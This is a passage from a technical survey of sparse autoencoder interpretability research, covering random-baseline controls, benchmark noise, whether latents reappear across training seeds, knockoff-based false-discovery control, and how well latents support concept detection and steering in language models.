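The researchers compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Both of their own measures passed this control. Matching scores fell clearly in both random conditions, and the scores for edited images dropped to nearly zero. Three existing measures did less well:

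- The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, hardly changed on either collection.
- The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which trains a classifier to predict attributes from latents, hardly changed on CUB. According to the paper's main text, it did fall on COCO.
- CKNNA, which measures whether images that were close together before encoding stay close afterwards, fell for random activations but was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

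The CKNNA result isn't surprising, because an untrained encoder computes random weighted sums, which tend to preserve distances. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the MonoSemanticity score over a whole SAE may not be a fair test of the score, because it was designed for single latents.

A good match with the labels doesn't guarantee the right response to edits. In TopK SAEs trained on CUB, matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Some matches in large dictionaries were probably coincidences, which become more common as the number of latents rises. Untrained SAEs also matched labels better when they were larger, so the researchers subtract an untrained SAE's score when they compare dictionaries of different sizes.

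These measures depend on the labels, so a latent for a real concept that nobody annotated gets no credit. The edits change the image rather than the network's activations, so they show that a latent tracks an attribute but not that the network uses the latent's direction.

### Scoring the same SAE twice

A test that easily distinguishes trained SAEs from random ones may still be too noisy to choose between two trained ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined this for the general quality measures in SAEBench. Chanin first scored the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times, changing only the test's seed.

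If the scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, the usual 95% threshold uses a multiplier of 2.78 rather than 1.96. Two SAEs scored once each must therefore differ by at least

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 3.93\, s .$$

The table shows this threshold for some of the measures. For the two that delete latents, the number deleted appears after the name.

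| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing with five latents, 113 data sets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

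For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

Chanin also scored four SAEs repeatedly as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Most measures improved, but targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal got worse in all four SAEs when the tests deleted 50 or more latents. When the tests deleted the usual ten, spurious correlation removal got worse in two of the SAEs, while targeted probe perturbation improved slightly in all four.

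A score that falls during training doesn't necessarily discredit the measure, because absorption shows that a lower training loss can come with worse latents. The results on artificial data with known directions are stronger evidence against these measures. At the usual setting, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE had recovered the true directions. Two of the gains that Saraswatula and Klindt reported for whitened ReLU SAEs were on these measures, so those gains are weak evidence that whitening helps.

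Probing scores tracked the recovery of the true directions better, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, but they barely differed between good dictionaries, even when those dictionaries were far from perfect. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single known concepts with over 99% accuracy, even though the average cosine between its directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79.

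The hardest comparison involved four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested groups each training step used. Chanin trained each version from three seeds and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the versions despite the variation between seeds and between stages of training. Four of those measure reconstruction. The other three measure factual editing, probing with one latent, and probing with five latents, with both kinds of probing done on the 113 data sets. For nine of the remaining scores, a different version scored best with each of the three seeds.

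A researcher who trains each version once and reports the best score could therefore easily be reporting the effect of the seed. The other 27 scores aren't necessarily faulty, since the four versions may be equally interpretable even if they differ in reconstruction.

### Randomising different parts

The result of a random control depends on what is randomized. Chanin made two randomized copies of a trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One has random weights and a threshold that keeps the average number of active latents the same as in the trained SAE. The other keeps the trained encoder, so each latent is active on the same texts, but shuffles the decoder directions among the latents.

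| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 3 data sets | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113 data sets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Factual editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

All six scores are lower with random weights. For targeted probe perturbation, the drop is weak evidence of a difference, because repeated scores for the trained SAE had a standard deviation of about 0.03. On probing and automated interpretability, the random SAE scores 85% to 88% as high as the trained one, so a score of 0.7 alone does not show that an SAE has learned anything.

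Shuffling the directions has no effect on probing or automated interpretability, because both depend only on when latents are active. A latent could have an excellent description and still add an unrelated direction to the reconstruction.

Factual editing detects both kinds of damage and varies little when repeated, but a low score may reflect poor reconstruction rather than what the latents mean. The damaged SAEs scored 0.29, well below the 0.5 or so expected from an edit with no effect, which suggests that they also disrupted facts they should have left alone, and poor reconstruction could cause that. Korznikov and colleagues' Soft-Frozen Decoder did as well on editing as full training.

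In all of these comparisons, and in Klotz and colleagues' experiments, the network kept its trained weights. A lower score for a random SAE therefore shows that training the SAE raises the score, but not that training the network does. Automated interpretability scores were lower for Chanin's random SAE, but stayed about the same when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random transformers.

The response to edited images is the most convincing of these measures, because it nearly vanished for an untrained SAE and doesn't depend on a written description. But an image network with random weights would still preserve some information about colour and pattern, and an SAE trained on its outputs might well have a latent that responds to yellow bellies. Running the same edited pairs through such a network would show how much of the score depends on what CLIP has learned.

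## Do separate training runs find the same components?

Another test of interpretability is to retrain the dictionary from a different random starting point, or seed, and see whether the same components appear. PCA finds the same components each time because it has no random start and its directions are unique unless two variances are equal. SAE training starts from random weights and can end at many different solutions. If those solutions are equally good but contain different latents, a readable latent belongs to only one of many ways to divide up the activations, and the network may not use that one.

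### When there is only one answer

Some differences between runs don't matter. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that an SAE stays the same if we reorder its latents, or if we rescale a latent's direction and adjust its activity to compensate. A unique solution therefore means one that is unique up to order and scale.

For a given dictionary $D$, suppose two codes $z$ and $z'$ each have at most $k$ nonzero entries and give the same vector. Then

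$$D(z - z') = 0,$$

and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, the difference must be zero and the two codes are identical.

The data can also determine the dictionary. Suppose three concepts have linearly independent directions, and each input contains two of them in varying strengths. The inputs fill three planes, one for each pair of concepts. A dictionary that reconstructs every input from two active entries needs two entries in each plane. If it has only three entries, each must lie in two planes, and two planes meet only along the direction of the concept they share. The three entries must therefore lie along the three concept directions.

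This argument fails if two of the concepts always occur together, because then no pair of planes separates them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that reconstruction can't reliably separate such concepts without further assumptions.

Two training runs also have to reach the unique solution. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will approach the one trained on all of it, as the data grow, under four conditions:

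- Both runs have the same objective.
- Both have enough data for their average loss to approximate the true average.
- Training gets close to the best possible solution.
- All the best solutions contain the same latents, apart from their order.

The last condition is called identifiability. The theorem assumes it, so it can't tell us whether a language model's activations satisfy it.

### From concepts to activations and back

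In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give a three-step argument for why sparse coding might recover real concepts. They suppose that a list of concepts $z$ generates an input $x = g(z)$, such as a photograph, and that a network turns this input into activations $y = f(x)$.

The first step relies on theorems about networks trained to recognise objects. Both $g$ and $f$ are complicated, but under certain assumptions their composition is linear, so $y = Az$ for some matrix $A$. The second step applies sparse coding to $y$, which recovers $z$ up to order if the concepts are sparse enough and $A$ is suitable. Since nobody knows the true $z$ to check the result against, the third step uses interpretability scores instead.

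If the first step is right, the activations for separate pictures of an elephant and a pink ball should add up to roughly those for a picture of both. Klindt and colleagues found this for ten examples in an image classifier, compared with a baseline, but not in the pixels. They also took the activations for an elephant, added those for a pink ball and subtracted those for a ball. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the activations for a pink elephant.

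The first step assumes that different combinations of concepts always produce different activations, while the second allows far more concepts than dimensions. A linear map can't satisfy both if every combination is possible. For example, if three concepts have equal-length directions $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ that are 120 degrees apart in a plane, then $g_1 + g_2 + g_3 = 0$, so an input containing all three equally produces the same activation as an input containing none. The argument can still work if such combinations never occur, but then it needs sparsity from the start.

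Real activations could break several of these conditions. Concepts arranged in a ring have no unique directions, and many pairs of concepts in text rarely occur apart. The theorems in the first step also require the network to reach the best possible solution for its task. They concern image recognition, whereas most SAE experiments use the middle layers of language models. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the latents are unique in practice.

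### Matching two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

The latents have no natural order, so the researchers paired them one to one to maximize the average cosine, first using the decoder directions and then, separately, the encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. A match at that level is very unlikely to be accidental, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. But matched directions can still differ by up to about 45 degrees, the angle that corresponds to a cosine of 0.7.

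By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs produced matches for some of the unshared latents, but with nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

Latents found in more of the SAEs had better description scores on average, but many unshared latents were also easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for accuracy. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to word fragments, often in other languages.

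The result also holds outside language models. In networks trained to solve physics equations, *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a mean cosine similarity of about 0.35 between matched latents from different seeds.

Dictionaries can also reconstruct activations about equally well but have few latents in common. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations about as well as the reference SAEs, but for BatchTopK, the share of matched latents was only 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

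Those figures may overstate the agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list for another type of SAE, the matched latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Dictionaries can also disagree because they differ in size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would produce a canonical set of latents, meaning a unique and complete set whose latents cannot be broken down further.

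In one experiment, latents from a larger SAE for GPT-2 small were added to a smaller one. Adding a latent with no close match in the smaller SAE usually improved reconstruction, because it captured something the smaller SAE had missed. Adding a latent with a close match usually made reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE reconstructed activations considerably worse when that latent was active.

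They then trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents to see whether each direction was a combination of a few simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

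This is good evidence that many latents have recognisable parts, but it doesn't show that the network assembles "Einstein" from those parts. Related concepts tend to have similar directions, and sparse coding will find patterns in any structured set of vectors. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the listed components may leave out much of each latent. The change with dictionary size is harder to dismiss, because it means that whether a latent exists can depend on the size the researcher chose.

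### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

A low rate of agreement could mean that every latent has a moderate chance of reappearing in another run, or that some always reappear and others never do. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and all were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order.

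They took one SAE as the reference and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. A latent $i$ with direction $v_i$ counted as present in run $s$ if any direction $v_j^{(s)}$ in that run had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. Its reappearance rate is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(v_i, v_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\},$$

where the braces count as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

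The average rate was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In this setting, one of their tables lists 52% of latents as stable and 10% as unstable, while another lists 45% and 8%.

The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%, but the studies aren't directly comparable because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, and they used larger dictionaries and different layers. Within the newer study, 0.5% to 4% of latents were unstable in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M with a dictionary of 65,536 latents.

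Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions, such as "no longer". Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy on a test set of 100.

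### Removing stable and unstable latents

Unstable latents also mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents to zero and measured the effect on explained variance and next-token prediction. Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on only 0.18%, so the researchers more than compensated by removing four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage on both measures.

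This result need not conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that about 47 of the 50 most important latents in a GPT-2 SAE had no match in another run, because the two experiments looked at different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues sampled from the whole stable group and the whole unstable group, so their results describe typical members of each. Delisle and Tan examined the most important latents, most of which were the tiles that divide up PC1. Across all latents, they found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility (0.11 to 0.19, depending on the model), which fits the masking result.

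The SAEs in the masking experiment may also have had fewer tiles. They explained about 89% of the variance, which is close to the 86% that Delisle and Tan measured outside PC1 in GPT-2 and far from the 99.6% they measured with PC1 included. PC1 therefore probably carried much less of the variance in the masking experiment, perhaps because Gerasimov and colleagues normalised the activations before training.

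The ranking also depends on how researchers remove a latent. Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's activity, only where it was active, with other values from its normal range instead of zero. With this method, 83% of the top 50 latents in GPT-2 had a match in another run. Only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B, so setting latents to zero can't fully explain why top-ranked latents lack matches.

### Different directions in the same subspace

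Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable latents are different choices of direction within a region that every run finds. They tested this with artificial data made from 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with eight directions active at a time. Eighty directions were unrestricted, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but the latents for the twenty reappeared across runs only about a quarter of the time. The uniqueness argument predicts this difficulty, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Still, the runs agreed on the plane much more than expected by chance.

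In GPT-2, the unstable latents were also concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions a set of directions uses, was 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. The main dimensions used by one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents from other runs.

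The shared region is still very large, with an effective rank of 59%, or about 450 dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would contain 59% of a random vector's energy on average. There is better evidence that the region is distinctive: a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked almost as well in others. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable latent.

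They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stable latents largely disappeared, although many latents still had descriptions that scored well. Reappearance therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which automated interpretability would not have done reliably. This result covers only one model, but it makes reappearance a useful check alongside tests that random networks can pass.

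### The price of agreement

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Changing the type of SAE had a larger effect, as the next table shows. One type, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to work with several numbers of active latents.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
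|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The L1 penalty nearly eliminated unstable latents but lowered explained variance by about six percentage points compared with TopK at a similar L0. JumpReLU lowered it by less than one point and had only a third as many unstable latents as TopK.

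Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, restrict the dictionary more directly. They tie each direction to archetypes, reference points computed from the training data, which limits how much separate runs can differ. The original experiments used image models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

To reduce this instability, they pooled the dictionaries from several runs, dropped any latent with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible latents and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. It had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE and far fewer unstable latents.

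The pooled SAE scored 0.850 on SAEBench's automated interpretability test, compared with 0.818 for a standard SAE. It scored slightly lower on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but both gaps were smaller than the smallest differences Chanin found reliable for similar versions of those tests.

The main drawback of pooling is that it requires training several SAEs to get one, although a modest number was enough. The final round of training also made some of the selected latents less reproducible, which suggests that a dictionary needs some less stable directions to reconstruct activations well.

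None of these methods can correct a mistake that every run makes. With hedging, a latent mixes two correlated concepts because that direction gives the lowest error, so every successful run would find the same mixed latent. Absorption can be reproducible for the same reason. Disagreement between runs is therefore stronger evidence against a latent than agreement is for it.

### Controlling false discoveries

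Even in a single dictionary, some latents match a label only by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this problem with knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries. Each latent gets an artificial copy, the knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information of its own about the label. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the latents and their knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives to latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight it gives to the knockoff, the latent's score is

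$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| .$$

A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many of the scores above $t$ are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method uses the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1 .$$

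Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The test covered the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents and selected 129. At most 11 latents can have scored below $-t$, because a twelfth would have raised the ratio to 13/129, just over 10%.

The 10% guarantee holds only if the knockoffs imitate the latents accurately. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, but an SAE latent is never negative and is usually zero on most inputs, so the true error rate could be higher than 10%.

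Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75% of latents the test rejected are noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. A latent could represent something real, such as place names, without helping to predict whether a review is positive. The test may also reject a latent that tracks sentiment if other latents already carry the same information. Because the experiment used only one SAE, it doesn't show how many of the 129 selected latents would reappear in another training run.

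## Does interpretability make components useful for prediction and steering?

A latent can reappear in every training run and still have the wrong description. One way to check the description is to use the latent. If it represents golf, its activity should help detect texts about golf, and turning it up should make the model write about golf. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to become more useful in applications, and using latents in applications can also help test their descriptions.

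### Testing 500 descriptions

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both prediction and steering on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published descriptions of latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each concept, and the Gemma model's ordinary responses served as texts without it. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

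The detection score (AUROC) is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the researchers added a direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and being fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

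$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or 0 if any rating is 0. An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, while a fluent answer that is full of golf but ignores the instruction scores 0. The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept on five instructions and measured the score on five others.

The table gives averages over the four layers. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The PCA method uses PC1 of the activations on texts with the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for detection and steering together. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of extra weights.

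| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The SAE latents did worse than difference in means on both tests, though better than PCA. Choosing latents with labelled texts instead of by their descriptions greatly improved detection, so the latent chosen by description was often not the best detector. But a classifier that only counted words, without using the network, did almost as well as the latents chosen with labelled texts. High detection scores on these texts are therefore weak evidence about what the activations represent.

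The PCA result is unsurprising. If half of the texts contain a concept that adds $s$ times a unit direction to the activations, the concept contributes a variance of $s^2/4$. PC1 will follow something else if another difference between the texts, such as their subject, has more variance. Using only texts with the concept doesn't help, because subtracting the mean removes whatever they all share. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between using only these texts and using all of them. The emotion and persona studies got readable components by first averaging away other differences between the texts.

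Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than PCA. The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for steering with it. Suppose an activation vector is $(s + n, n)$, where $s$ is the strength of the concept and $n$ is unrelated noise. The dot product with $(1, -1)$ is exactly $s$, so a probe should learn that direction. But increasing $s$ changes only the first coordinate, while steering along $(1, -1)$ would also change the second. Difference in means finds $(1, 0)$, because the noise averages out. An SAE has separate directions for detecting and steering, in its encoder and decoder, so this example doesn't explain why its latents steered badly.

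Poor descriptions may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues say that the published descriptions often focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts. If a latent's description is wrong, the benchmark scores the latent against the wrong concept. AxBench is therefore a fairer test of latents together with their descriptions than of the latents themselves.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

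If wrong descriptions cause bad steering, SAEs with more accurate descriptions should steer better. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each. The SAEs covered three language models, five designs and six values of L0 from about 50 to 820. For each SAE, they computed SAEBench's automated interpretability score for 1,000 latents, sampled 100 of those latents as steering concepts, and rated the steered text as in AxBench.

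The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this correlation is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable one also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The two shares were therefore about 65% and 35%. This is a weak relationship, especially since a wrong description should lower both scores.

The correlation also depended on sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at 320 and −0.22 at 520. The average across the six L0 levels was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. Some of the overall correlation may come from sparser SAEs doing better on both measures. But each level had only 15 SAEs, and steering scores based on a few instructions per concept are probably noisy, as several SAEBench scores are.

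These correlations are between averages for whole SAEs, so they don't show how well an individual latent's interpretability predicts its own steering score. The correlation across individual latents could be stronger or weaker.

### Readable latents with little effect

An automated interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, while steering depends on what later layers do with its direction. Suppose a later unit computes $w \cdot h$ from the activation vector $h$. Adding $\alpha$ times a latent's direction $v$ changes the result by

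$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) - w \cdot h = \alpha\,(w \cdot v).$$

If $w \cdot v$ is zero, the latent has no effect on that unit at any strength, though its description may still be perfect. The residual stream can carry information about a word through many layers even if no later layer uses it.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from physics. IceCube is a detector in the Antarctic ice that records light produced by particles. PolarBERT, a transformer trained on simulated IceCube events, summarises each event as a vector of 256 numbers. A small output network uses only this vector to estimate the direction the neutrino came from.

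The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these vectors. One latent was active on bright, clean events (those with a lot of light and few pulses likely to be noise). It distinguished them from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91, which fell to 0.79 when the researchers matched the events on brightness, number of pulses and direction. But removing the latent changed the direction error by only 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated latents that were active equally often. Replacing the whole vector with its average moved the estimated direction by 56 degrees.

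The researchers then trained a second output network on the same vectors to predict how large the direction error would be. Removing the same latent now had a clear effect, multiplying the predicted error (plus one degree) by about 1.36. Removing equivalent latents in three other SAEs, trained from different seeds, also had clear effects. The information was already in the vector, but the first output network barely used it. In a language model, a latent could likewise matter for some tasks but have no visible effect on the instructions in a steering test.

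Another latent affected the direction estimate even though it failed validation. It tended to be more active on brighter events, but it did not distinguish bright events from dim ones well enough to pass. Setting it to zero increased the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees, and raising it too far above its usual value also increased the error, by varying amounts. It evidently helped to keep the vector within its normal range, but a person couldn't use it to turn the estimated direction one way or the other.

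### Choosing latents by their effect

If many readable latents have little effect, one solution is to measure the effect and choose latents accordingly. Wang and colleagues amplified one latent at a time and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. For the $k$ most likely tokens, with probabilities $p_j$, they computed

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

with and without the amplification. If the top two probabilities go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, for example, $C_2$ rises from 0.69 to 1.20. They ranked the latents by the size of the change, in either direction. The table compares their method with the output score, an earlier measure of a latent's effect on the output that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov proposed in 2025.

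| Model | Steering, no selection | Selected by output score | Selected by change in $C_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Both methods improved steering considerably, although the maximum score is 2. Wang and colleagues claim an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply about 30%. They also tried several groups of latents from each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which could raise the result even if the ranking were uninformative.

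They also conclude that interpretability stops mattering, or even becomes harmful, among the latents that steer best. They correlate each SAE's interpretability with the percentage by which selection improved its steering, and find a correlation of −0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero. This doesn't test the conclusion directly, because the percentage gain also depends on how well the SAE steered before selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100%, compared with 200% for the first. Interpretability could therefore predict good steering after selection without correlating with the percentage gain.

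Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied to AxBench by changing how latents get their descriptions. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, with the tags that users had chosen, such as "baseball", as labels. A latent counted as detecting a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They then looked for the latent and tag that matched best, using a version of F1 that gives extra weight to false positives:

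$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)} .$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and the researchers set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. If 50 of 1,000 posts have the tag, $c$ is about 53. A latent that detects 30 of the 50 and one post without the tag has an ordinary F1 of 0.74 but an adjusted score of 0.45. A latent that detects 20 of the 50 and nothing else scores 0.57 on both. The adjusted score favours latents with few false positives, even if they miss many tagged posts. This makes sense for steering, since a latent doesn't have to detect every text about baseball to make the model write about it.

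After dropping rare tags and latents with low output scores, Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best tag-latent pairs. In Gemma 2 9B, the latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting. Leaving the output score out of the selection made only a modest difference, so a good match with human labels was by itself a fairly good guide to a latent's effect.

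The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's own concepts, not on the Stack Exchange tags. The tags were probably easier, since prompting also scored better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the gap between SAEs and prompting on the concept rating nearly closed, which easier labels alone wouldn't explain. They also say AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so the choice of steering strength probably doesn't explain the improvement.

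The two studies also test different claims. AxBench samples from all the published descriptions and finds that a typical one is a poor guide to steering. Jørgensen and Hansen select the best matches and find that some latents have the effects their labels suggest. These findings are compatible, and neither requires SAEs to beat prompting. Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because language models learn to follow instructions during training, but comparing SAEs with it doesn't test whether a latent's description is right.

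### Locating a known variable

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), uses a more specific causal test. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25, and a researcher thinks certain components record whether to carry a one. The researcher replaces their values with those from a run on 31 + 42, which needs no carrying. If the components hold only that variable, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Any other change suggests that they hold something else or only part of the variable.

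The best method in this part of the benchmark was distributed alignment search, which uses examples of such swaps to learn the directions that hold a variable. SAE latents did no better than the network's own neurons. This counts against SAEs more than losing to a supervised method does, because neurons need no extra training and are usually much harder to describe.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark, in which methods that transform the activations nonlinearly produced substantial improvements. Some variables may therefore not lie along straight directions. But a flexible transformation can compute more of the variable itself, so its success is weaker evidence about how the network stores that variable.

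### Probing with latents

An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so the latents can't contain information about a concept that the vector lacks. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, detecting a concept from the latents could therefore never work better than detecting it from the activations. With few examples, the latents could work better if one of them already matches the concept, because the classifier only has to find that latent. Restricting the classifier to meaningful latents might also keep it from fitting labeling errors.

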